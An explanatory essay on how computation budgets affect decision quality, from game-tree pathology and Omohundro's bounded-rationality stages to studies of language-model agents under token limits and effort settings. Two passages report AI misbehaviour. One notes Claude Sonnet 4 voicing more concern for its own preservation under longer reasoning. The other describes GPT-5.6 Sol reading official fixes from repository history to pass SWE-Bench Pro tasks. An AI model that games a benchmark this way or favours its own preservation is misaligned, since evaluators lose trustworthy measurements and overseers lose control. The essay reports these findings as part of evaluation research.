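A perfect game player looks ahead to the end of the game, but a program that comes closer to this by looking further ahead does not always make better choices. *Pathology on game trees* (1980), by the computer scientist Dana Nau, describes a large class of games in which deeper search makes a program's choices more and more random, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

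Searching further ahead can make a program choose worse. Imagine a game with two moves in every position. Positions at the edge of the program's search are won or lost independently of their neighbours, and at every depth about 62% of positions are wins for the player to move. The program misjudges each of these edge positions 10% of the time. It treats its judgements as facts and reasons backwards from them, assuming best play by both sides. When it must choose between a winning move and a losing one, it chooses wrongly 10% of the time if it judges the two resulting positions directly, 13% if it looks two moves ahead, and 19% if it looks five moves ahead.

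The errors grow because the backward reasoning depends heavily on single judgements. A position is lost if both of its moves lead to winning positions for the opponent. The program recognises the loss only if it judges both positions correctly, which happens 81% of the time.

Deeper search generally makes real chess programs stronger. In chess, neighbouring positions tend to have similar prospects, and Nau found that this kind of dependence can remove the pathology. The program in the example also treats unreliable judgements as certain and discards its earlier judgements when it searches deeper. If it weighed all of them by their reliability, extra search could not make its choices worse on average, apart from the time the search takes. But weighing them correctly takes more computation and requires accurate information about their reliability. Language models can also do worse when they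 reason for longer.

### When ignoring information helps

An agent that learns from experience has to decide how much detail to take from its data. Suppose a delivery company wants to predict delivery times in ten districts. The districts' true averages have a variance of 20, and individual deliveries vary around their district's average with a variance of 100. The company could use a separate average for each district, one average for all ten, or a weighted mixture of the two. The table shows the expected squared error in estimating a district's true average.

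| Method | 2 past deliveries per district | 20 past deliveries per district |
|---|---|---|
| Separate averages | 50 | 5 |
| One average for all | 23 | 18.5 |
| Best weighted mixture | 18 | 4.1 |

With little data, the separate district averages mostly reflect chance, so using one average for all districts more than halves the error. With ten times as much data, the separate averages are much better. This is the trade-off between bias, the consistent error of a simple method, and variance, the tendency of a flexible method to change too much with each new sample.

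Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use this trade-off to explain why simple heuristics can beat complex models. One heuristic, take-the-best, guesses which of two things is larger, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks clues, such as whether a city has a major football team, starting with those that have been most reliable, and uses the first clue that distinguishes the two to decide. Across 20 data sets, multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, fitted the known cases slightly better (77% correct against 75%), but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases (71% against 68%).

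Investors face the same problem. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compares dividing money equally among assets with the textbook method of choosing a portfolio, which requires estimating returns and risks from past prices. For 25 assets, the paper estimates that the textbook method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better than equal division.

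These heuristics beat particular complex models, but they don't beat the ideal. In the delivery example, the weighted mixture is better than both simpler methods at either sample size. It puts 29% of the weight on the district's own average with 2 deliveries per district, and 80% with 20. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reports a similar pattern in a family of Bayesian models with take-the-best and regression-like methods at its extremes. Models in between usually predicted best, which means that giving a clue less weight was usually better than ignoring it.

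However, the company needs to know how much the districts really differ to find the right weights, and with little data it may not. Gigerenzer's main claim is that a heuristic works when it suits its environment, so an agent that does not know its environment cannot assume that a more elaborate method is closer to the best choice. It can test both the heuristic and the more elaborate method on cases it did not learn from, if it has enough cases to set some aside.

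## How results change when computing power is cut

The best method for an agent depends on its computing power as well as its data. To study this, Omohundro defined a rationally shaped system as the limited system that a fully rational designer would choose to maximise the designer's expected utility. Such systems become more elaborate as computing power grows. Reversing this sequence suggests what an agent should give up when its computing power is cut.

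### From one fixed action to full rationality

Omohundro models the limited system as a machine with an internal state $M_t$. Each percept $S_t$ changes the state by a fixed rule, $M_t=T(S_t,M_{t-1})$, and the state determines the action $A_t^M$. The designer has a utility function $U$ and a prior $P$, and chooses from the class $C$ of machines that stay within the limits on time and memory:

$$\operatorname{argmax}_{A^M\in C}\sum_{S_1,\ldots,S_N}P(S_1,\ldots,S_N\mid A_1^M,\ldots,A_N^M)\,U(S_1,\ldots,S_N)$$

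This differs from the formula for perfect rationality because the designer picks one machine in advance instead of picking each action separately. The idea is close to bounded optimality, but Omohundro applies it to a wider range of designers, including evolution and AI systems that redesign themselves. Neither is fully rational, so the definition fits them only roughly.

With almost no computing power, a system has to take the same action every time. This is enough on the short line where always going left is perfectly rational. With a little more, it can respond to what it senses. Suppose a grid has food at its centre and electric shocks around its edge, and the system senses only whether it is left of, right of or level with the centre, and whether it is above, below or level with it. There are nine possible readings, so the system can act perfectly rationally using a table that lists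 one action for each.

The next stage is learning, which helps when the designer does not know everything about the environment. Suppose a system can pull either of two levers, each with its own unknown chance of giving a reward of 1, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A system that always pulls the same lever averages a total reward of 1 over two pulls. A system with one bit of memory can average about 1.08 by staying with the first lever if it gives a reward and switching if it doesn't. After a reward, the chance that the same lever gives another is 2/3. After no reward, that chance is only 1/3, while the other lever's chance is 1/2.

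Further stages add a memory for past events and then deliberation. Deliberation is useful when the system could be in any of many complicated environments and lacks room to store a full set of responses for each. The designer can instead store a compressed description of each environment, and the system works out its responses once it knows which one it is in. The next stages are metareasoning and self-improvement, and the last is full rationality, when the system doesn't need to improve itself.

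Omohundro illustrates the early stages with environments that suit them, so these examples don't prove that the best programs always appear in this order. On the short line, the sequence ends at the first stage.

### The resource-utility curve

A resource-utility curve shows the best expected utility attainable with each amount of computing resources. Omohundro claims that the curve never falls as resources increase and is usually concave, meaning that each addition raises expected utility by less than the one before. Omohundro's reason is that the first bit of computation captures the broad structure of the environment, and later additions only fill in details.

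The curve never falls as computing power increases, because a system can leave spare resources idle. This argument also assumes that the designer chooses the program anew for each budget. A fixed program may get worse with more computation. For example, a game program might always search as deep as it can, even in a game where deeper search leads to worse moves. The designer could avoid this loss by making the program stop searching sooner.

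The argument also assumes that nobody else reacts to the system's resources. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, giving both players more memory can leave them both worse off, because the mostly cooperative equilibrium in Neyman's theorem requires limited memory.

If computing resources have a price, Omohundro's rule is to add them until the slope of the curve equals the price. In a simple environment the curve levels off early, so a small machine can be the better choice. Omohundro uses this to explain why insects with tiny brains survive alongside mammals.

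### The same machine at other speeds

Russell and Subramanian's machine with three decision procedures is a test case for both claims. The procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds at normal speed, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds. The table shows how changing the processor's speed affects several programs.

| Program | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed | Four times normal speed |
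|---|---|---|---|---|
| First procedure | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Second procedure | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.4375 |
| Third procedure | 0 | 0.21 | 0.455 | 0.5775 |
| All three in order | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.435 | 0.5675 |
| Best program | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.455 | 0.5775 |

At normal speed, running only the second procedure is one of the best programs, with a value of 0.25. At half speed it takes the full 10 seconds, so it never finishes before the deadline and its value falls to 0. A designer who could choose again would switch to the first procedure and get 0.12. Of the 0.25 lost, 0.13 is due to the slower processor and 0.12 to keeping a program that no longer suits it.

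Running all three procedures in order is at most 0.02 below the best at each of these four speeds. A designer who doesn't know how fast the machine will be could therefore choose this program and lose little. It works at half speed because the first procedure still finishes at 4 seconds, and it does well at high speed because it usually has time to reach the third.

As Omohundro claims, the best value never falls as speed increases. Speeds between those in the table show that the curve is not concave everywhere, although the table's values look concave from half speed upwards. Below one-fifth of normal speed, no procedure can finish in time and the value is 0. Each procedure has diminishing returns, but the slope jumps when a better procedure becomes worth using. This happens at 70% of normal speed with the second procedure and at 120% with the third. Going from 60% to 70% adds less than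 0.01, while going from 70% to 80% adds about 0.045.

These jumps affect how a designer should divide computing power. Suppose two such machines share a processor that runs at 1.4 times normal speed. If each gets half the processing power, each has a value of 0.143, for a total of 0.286. If one gets all of it, the total is 0.35.

They also mean that Omohundro's rule can give several answers. If each unit of normal speed costs 0.2, the slope equals the price at about 0.45, 1.12 and 1.57 times normal speed. The values of these options, after subtracting the price, are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.07. A designer who starts with a slow machine and adds speed only while each small addition adds more value than it costs will stop at 0.45, the worst of the three.

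### Taking search away from a game player

Board games provided some of the first clear measurements of how learning systems perform with less computation. In 2017, DeepMind reported results for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that combines a trained neural network with a search through possible moves. With search and five seconds per move, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, choosing each move without looking ahead, was rated 3,055. That gap implies that the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Even so, the network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

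More computation during training can reduce the amount of search a network needs during play. In 2021, Andy Jones measured this trade-off in the board game Hex. With ten times as much computation in training, a network could reach the same playing strength using about one-fifteenth of the computation during play, until the search could not be reduced further.

If this trade-off holds, the extra training reduces total computation for a program that plays enough games. Training ten times as much adds nine times the original training computation and cuts the computation used in play by fourteen-fifteenths. The total therefore falls if the program would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times as much computation in play as in its original training.

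### Language-model agents with fewer tokens

For language models that work as agents, the budget is usually a number of tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in an early 2026 post that, until recently, a larger budget rarely changed the results of its cybersecurity tests. Many models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so they soon stopped making progress.

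McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and allowed each run between 5 and 30 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. When a run became too long for the model to handle at once, it replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. Each model tried each task five times with feedback on each answer and five times without.

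The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that published evaluations usually allow and the largest budget tested. Where the usual budget is a range, the table starts from its upper end. The last column gives the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
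| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small because the usual budget is close to the largest one tested. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. However, the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

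A steady gain for every tenfold increase means the curve is logarithmic. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, going from 1 to 2 million tokens adds 3 points, but going from 9 to 10 million adds less than half a point. On a linear axis, the curve is concave, as Omohundro expected. Charts of test-time compute, the subject of Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), often have a logarithmic axis, which turns the curve into a straight line and can make it look like steady progress. On a logarithmic curve, halving the budget lowers the score by the same number of points whether the agent starts with 10 million tokens or 100 million.

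### Steps that add up to a smooth curve

Success on a single task usually rises in a step as the token budget grows, because the agent fails until it has enough tokens to finish. One of AISI's tests is a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Averaging over tasks with different requirements makes the score change more gradually with the budget. Suppose a benchmark has five tasks, which need 10,000, 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens. Within that range, each tenfold increase in the budget per task lets the agent complete one more task and raises its score by 20 percentage points. Cutting the budget from 10 million to 100,000 tokens lowers the score from 80% to 40%, because the agent can no longer complete the tasks that need 1 million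 and 10 million tokens.

AISI's data fit this explanation. AISI compared the time a skilled person would need for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to complete it, across 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from the evaluation group METR. Tokens rose with human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long takes a model about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied a good deal around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

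AISI also estimated the length of cybersecurity task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. For the best models at the time, that length was about 14 hours with a budget of 50 million tokens and 2 hours with 2.5 million. Cutting the budget to one-twentieth cut the task length to about one-seventh.

Newer models lose more from a cut in computing power because they make better use of large token budgets. Among models released over the previous year, the length of tasks they could manage grew about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on every benchmark they compared, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending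 on the task set.

### How the curves were measured

AISI states that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, while the table above shows gains of 1.3 points or less. These figures are compatible because AISI starts from a much smaller budget, and the models have already made most of that improvement by 7 million tokens.

The curves of McFadyen and colleagues can't fall, because a run counts as a success once the model submits a correct answer, even if it later submits a wrong one. In practice, someone has to know which answer to use. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores were lower on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. The drop was largest on HealthBench, because models there reached good answers and then replaced them with worse ones.

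The low end of each curve also comes from runs with much higher limits. The score at 1 million tokens is what a run with a limit of 10 million had reached by then. A model told at the start that it had only 1 million might have worked differently. In terms of the three procedures, these curves show how a fixed program does when it runs out of time, so they may understate what the best program for a small budget could do.

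A larger budget helps more when models get feedback on their answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more answers added 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they were not. On TerminalBench, models got 90% of the benefit of resubmitting within 5 answers with feedback, but needed up to 14 without it. An agent that can run its code and see whether it works gets this kind of feedback, while one that gives medical advice usually does not.

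### One long attempt or several short ones

An agent with a fixed number of tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten independent runs with the same total budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. At the largest budgets, ten runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, they added only about 3 points.

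When the total budget is small, a single run often does better than ten runs that share it. Ten runs overtake one at about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Below these totals, each of the ten runs ends before it makes useful progress. A designer whose budget for Humanity's Last Exam falls from 1 million to 100,000 tokens should therefore switch from ten runs to one, just as the designer of the three-procedure machine should change programs when the machine runs at half speed.

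The comparison favours ten runs because it assumes someone can pick out the correct one. Even so, three of the newer models did worse with ten runs than with one on FrontierMath at the full 10 million tokens.

### Effort settings

A token limit cuts off a model's reasoning, which may have been structured for a longer run. A reasoning-effort setting adjusts the amount of reasoning before the run starts, which is closer to choosing a new program for the budget. Raschka (2026) notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, with about five or six effort settings each.

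Results for these settings vary as much as those for token budgets. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test in which agents forecast replayed world events, GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its setting rose, but the highest setting was no better than the one below it. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a set of questions about office documents, GPT-5.5's accuracy stayed between 59.1% and 59.8% across four settings, although the lowest used about half as much computation as the highest. Switching from the lowest setting to the more powerful "Pro" mode with extended thinking raised accuracy by 4 points but made each answer take 6.8 times as long.

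### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Cutting computation sometimes improves the result. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which language models do worse when they reason for longer. In the simplest task, the correct answer is always two. The model reads that someone has two things, such as an apple and an orange, then reads up to five irrelevant pieces of mathematics or computer code, and is then asked how many fruits there are.

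The researchers either asked for more or less reasoning, or left the length to the model, collected five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. With mathematical distractions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it did not reason, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with both methods when it reasoned at length. With code as the distraction, its accuracy fell to about 80% when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

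DeepSeek's R1 had a steeper decline, from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractions, but only when the model chose how long to reason. The cause is unclear, because confusion may lead a model to write more, in which case stopping it earlier would not help. The results for Claude Opus 4 are better evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy, since its accuracy also fell when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

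In their reasoning, the models tended to try to use everything in the question. They sometimes considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions. OpenAI's o3 was less easily distracted, but it did worse when the question resembled a famous paradox, apparently because it treated an easy question as a hard one. In another task, predicting students' grades, models that reasoned longer moved from sensible assumptions to plausible but misleading clues. A few worked examples mostly corrected this. Longer reasoning also led Claude Sonnet 4 to express more concern for its own preservation.

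Gema and colleagues had to build tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. Longer reasoning can therefore still be worthwhile overall. If it adds 10 percentage points on 90% of tasks and subtracts 10 on the rest, average accuracy rises by 8 points. An agent that could identify the tasks where longer reasoning helps, and use it only on those, would gain 9.

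*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) still finds that models can do worse when they reason more. Models recognised questions that have no definite answer 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, and 66.5%, 64.7%, 64.4% and 62.1% of the time as the instructions asked for progressively more reasoning. Reasoning made little difference on comparable questions that did have an answer. Most of the drop came between no reasoning and the shortest reasoning, so a moderate cut in length would recover only a few points.

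*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured accuracy at successive points in the reasoning of six models. On average, the models kept reasoning well past the point where their accuracy was highest, and ended 5.6 to 13.4 points below it. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the highest point is known only afterwards and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. If a model's true accuracy stayed at 50% throughout, and researchers estimated it from ten answers at each of 20 points, the highest estimate would average about 79%. But declines became more common relative to improvements later in the reasoning, which suggests that some of the loss is real.

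Stopping a model's reasoning early does not reliably prevent it from reaching a correct answer and then reasoning its way out of it. In one experiment in *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), early stopping raised the rate at which this happened from 10.1% to 18.4% with one limit and to 14.1% with another. How much reasoning a model can use well seems to depend partly on how it was trained. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes models that benefit from long reasoning on hard problems from models that do better with short reasoning at every level of difficulty.

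### Beyond the lengths used in training

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, separates two reasons why a larger budget might help. Suppose a developer trains a model on tasks that allow at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The model may improve with more tokens only up to that length, since it has never learned to use more, or it may keep improving at a million or a billion tokens. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

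The distinction determines how much a cut matters. If the first model has a budget of 10 million tokens, the developer can cut the budget to 100,000 without losing anything, but the same cut would make the second model worse.

One unusually long training task should not set the limit, because a model is unlikely to learn much from it. Tillman therefore sets the limit, $N$, so that 99% of all training computation goes to tasks that each use at most $N$. In Tillman's example, every task uses $10^{17}$ operations except one, which uses $10^{21}$. The exception uses as much computation as 10,000 ordinary tasks, so $N$ stays at $10^{17}$ only if there are at least 990,000 ordinary tasks.

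Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope compares performance beyond $N$ with what the earlier trend would predict. If $f$ is the curve fitted to results below $N$, the slope at a larger amount of computation $C$ is the number $p$ for which

$$\text{performance}(C)=f(N)+p\,[f(C)-f(N)]$$

Suppose a model gains 10 points with every tenfold increase up to its training limit, where it scores 40%. The trend predicts 50% at ten times the limit. The slope is 0.5 if the model scores 45% there and 0 if it stays at 40%.

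Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 barely extrapolated, and that developers began to master extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Tillman expects the highest ceilings where partial progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. This fits AISI's finding that larger budgets help most when agents can check their work.

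Outsiders can't easily test the idea, because developers rarely publish how much computation each training task used. The newer models that kept improving on FrontierMath up to 10 million tokens may extrapolate better than the older ones, or their developers may have trained them on longer tasks. If the longer training tasks explain the improvement, scores could level off soon after the largest budget tested.

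## Whether AI agents spend computation where it matters

A curve of scores against budgets shows how much an agent gains from more computation on average, but not whether it uses that computation on the tasks where it helps most. An agent can improve steadily with a larger budget and still waste much of it on questions it has already answered or will never answer. To test how well agents allocate computation, researchers have given them several questions to answer within a shared token budget, and have run the same tasks at different effort settings to see how much the extra effort helped.

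### An exam with one shared budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave language models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model saw all the questions at once, along with the points for each and a budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. Its goal was to score as many points as possible, and it could take the questions in any order, skip some or come back to them. The researchers then asked for its answers, which did not count against the budget.

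The researchers built 50 exams of each length, reusing the same questions in different orders and with different point values. In some versions, every question was worth 10 points. In others, the points were random, from 1 to 15, or rose or fell with difficulty.

The study tested seven models on the exams: two small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

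The models reasoned through each exam in one long stretch, which the researchers divided by looking for the question labels. The table shows the rank correlation between the number of tokens spent on a question and its position, difficulty and points. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, −1 means they are opposite, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last row covers the five models other than DeepSeek-V4, and counts a question as worked on if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or returned to it.

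| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of tokens with position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Correlation of tokens with difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of tokens with points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Share of questions worked on | 80% | 61% | 40% |

The models mostly took the questions in the order given and spent fewer tokens on the later ones. In the 20-question exams, the five models each worked on about eight questions and spent no tokens on half of the exam's questions. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on fewer than five.

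A weak link between difficulty and token use can be reasonable, because a model should spend few tokens on a question that is too hard for it. Answering the questions in order is also reasonable if they are all worth the same and the model can't tell which ones are easy. But the point values were shown, and reading them takes almost no computation. Suppose a budget covers eight of 20 equally long questions, with random values from 1 to 15 points. Answering the first eight correctly earns 64 points on average, while answering the eight most valuable correctly earns about 98.

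Fan and colleagues also checked whether the models worked on the questions that offered the most points per token. They had each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then divided the question's points by the tokens the model used. A question the model got wrong counted as zero. In 10-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the models' selections overlapped 59% with the questions that had the most points per token, which is what choosing at random would give, and 76% with the earliest questions. About a third of all tokens went to questions that the same model got wrong even with the large budget.

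On long exams, splitting the budget equally would have worked better. All seven models scored higher when each question had its own prompt and an equal share of the budget than on the shared 20-question exam, by an average of 5 percentage points. On 5-question exams, scores were 2.6 points higher with the shared budget. Separate prompts also stop the questions from interfering with one another, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the budget was split.

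When the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the same questions came in the opposite order. The weaker models mostly scored about the same in both orders.

Telling the models to plan their token use helped them spread it over more questions. With 20 questions, the five smaller models worked on 54% of them instead of 40%. A hint that they could skip questions had a smaller effect, and a hint to recheck answers did not help. But planning did not make the five models favour valuable questions, and their correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Under the rule for dividing a budget, the last token used on each question should bring the same gain, and equal token use achieves this only when the questions are alike.

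Four of the models showed the same pattern on exams about short pieces of Python code. They worked through the questions almost exactly in printed order (correlation 0.99), and points again made almost no difference. The budget for each code exam was only about three times what one question typically needed, so the models could hardly spread it more evenly, and the planning prompt changed little.

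### What higher effort buys

Most users give an agent one task at a time and choose an effort setting for it. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied this setting for eight models: three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. The models answered questions on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and worked as agents on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro.

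Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort settings, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from "high" to the next setting up, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

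The clearest waste was on tasks that a model solved at every setting, where the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Increases for agents were typically smaller. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost for such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Much of the increase came from longer runs. The agent called the model 28 times instead of 15, and each call added the cost of rereading the growing record of its work.

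Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna always solved, it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls per task rather than 5.4.

These comparisons use hindsight. A model can't be sure beforehand that low effort will be enough, so extra checking may be worthwhile even if it changes nothing. But Claude Sonnet 5 added less checking on the tasks it failed, where checking was most needed. In a sample of Terminal-Bench runs, raising effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the average number of verification steps from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both settings, but only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

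Part of the apparent benefit of higher effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from finding the answer rather than working it out. The original test environment contained each software project's history, which could include the official repair. Sol read the official repair on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at its highest setting, while the share of tasks it solved rose from 61% to 77%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59% at both settings. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 44 tasks, but all eight models scored lower at their highest setting after these changes than before.

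### How much of the loss is luck

Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, so when Sol solved a task at one setting and failed it at the next, the difference may be due to chance. If 20 tasks each had a 50% chance of success at every setting, an agent moving from one setting to another would, on average, lose five of them and gain five others, even though effort had no effect. Sol's eight losses and five gains are well within this kind of variation. If each of the 13 changes were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time.

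For a better test, the researchers analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if at least one of the four runs succeeded at the lower setting and all four failed at the higher one. All five models they could compare lost at least one task each time the setting was raised. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 when the setting was raised from "high" to the next level.

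Even with four runs, a task can count as lost by chance. If a task had a 30% chance of success on every run at both settings, it would count as lost 18% of the time. Sun and colleagues say that the losses occurred at rates comparable to chance, and do not claim that higher effort made any particular task harder. The evidence that cost increased is much stronger, since the increases appeared in every model and again in the repeated runs.

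### Starting low and escalating

If the right amount of effort depends on the task, an agent might choose it after reading the task. Sun and colleagues let models do this and found no consistent advantage over assigning effort at random. They got better results by running each task at the lowest effort setting first, then starting over at the highest if a check showed that the attempt had failed.

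Let $p$ be the chance that the low-effort attempt succeeds, and let $c_L$ and $c_H$ be the costs of a low and a high attempt. If $c_H$ is the same for every task, escalating costs $c_L+(1-p)c_H$ on average, so it is cheaper than always using high effort when

$$c_L<p\,c_H$$

Suppose an agent tries each task at low effort first and retries at high effort if it fails. If a low-effort attempt uses 40% as much computation as a high-effort one, this approach saves computation only if the low-effort attempts succeed more than 40% of the time. In practice the threshold is somewhat higher, because the tasks that low effort solves tend to take little computation at high effort too.

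Escalation solved at least as many tasks as the highest setting for every model and benchmark. The median saving was 25% on the mathematics problems, 42% on the science questions and 16% on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, escalation raised Sol's success rate from 83% to 89% and cut its cost by 17%, but it increased the cost of four of the eight models, including DeepSeek-V4 Flash by 88%.

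The success figures overstate the advantage of escalation because it gets two attempts at a task, while the fixed setting gets one. The researchers calculated its results from existing runs, so it could not do worse than the highest setting. They therefore also compared it with other ways of using two attempts on DeepSWE. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. For GLM-5.2, "low" means its "high" setting, the lowest with reasoning turned on.

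| Model | Low, then low again | Low, then highest | Highest, then highest again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

The best policy depends on what a solved task is worth. At $30 per task, the best policy is escalation for Sol, two attempts at the low setting for Sonnet 5, and two attempts at the highest setting for GLM-5.2. For Sol, moving from the policy in the first column to the one in the second costs about $12 per extra task solved, and moving from the second to the third costs about $73 per extra task.

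The cost should also include the user's time. Sun and colleagues valued waiting at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, and found that waiting made up more than half the total cost of agent tasks in their main comparison. Including waiting raised the saving from escalation for GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench from 5% to 20%. Valuing waiting this way assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works.

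Escalation also requires a reliable way to tell that an attempt has failed. Sun and colleagues used the benchmarks' own grading, which a user with a new task does not have. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, instead simulated a rule that escalated on evidence of difficulty. They ran Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at three settings on 25 hard software repairs, each involving at least two files.

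| Setting | Opus 5: solved | Opus 5: cost per solved task | Sonnet 5: solved | Sonnet 5: cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 of 25 | $0.75 | 12 of 25 | $1.76 |
| High | 18 of 25 | $1.89 | 19 of 25 | $2.32 |
| Extra high | 16 of 25 | $3.62 | 17 of 25 | $3.00 |

No other setting solved as many tasks as Opus 5 at low effort for less money. Raising Opus 5 to high effort solved one more task but added about $21 to the total cost. At high effort, Sonnet 5 solved every task it had solved at low effort and seven more, at about $3.30 for each extra task. Opus 5 at low effort solved five more tasks than Sonnet 5 at low effort and cost 40% less, so switching models would have been better than raising Sonnet 5's effort. Single runs were also unreliable here. When the researchers repeated ten tasks on which Sonnet 5's settings had produced different results, both settings solved six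 of them.

The escalation rule did not improve on the fixed settings. For Sonnet 5 it did about as well as always using extra-high effort, and for Opus 5 it did worse than always using low effort. The rule raised the effort on 64% to 68% of tasks, although Opus 5 had failed only 32% of them at low effort, so many of the second attempts were unnecessary.

Agents adjust their effort somewhat to the difficulty of the task without being told to. At the same low effort setting, Sonnet 5 took about 35 turns on these hard repairs and 6 on a separate set of simpler tasks. Both models solved all eight simpler tasks at low effort. Maximum effort raised the cost per success on those tasks by 1.5 to 2.8 times and resulted in one failure.

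The user's wording also affects how much an agent computes. In Weinberger and Hozez's main experiment, asking six open-weight models to propose and compare several approaches multiplied their reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4. Across all their tests of this wording, the success rate was 95.2%, compared with 96.5% for a plain request. The tasks were small, so comparing approaches may still help in larger projects with real design choices.

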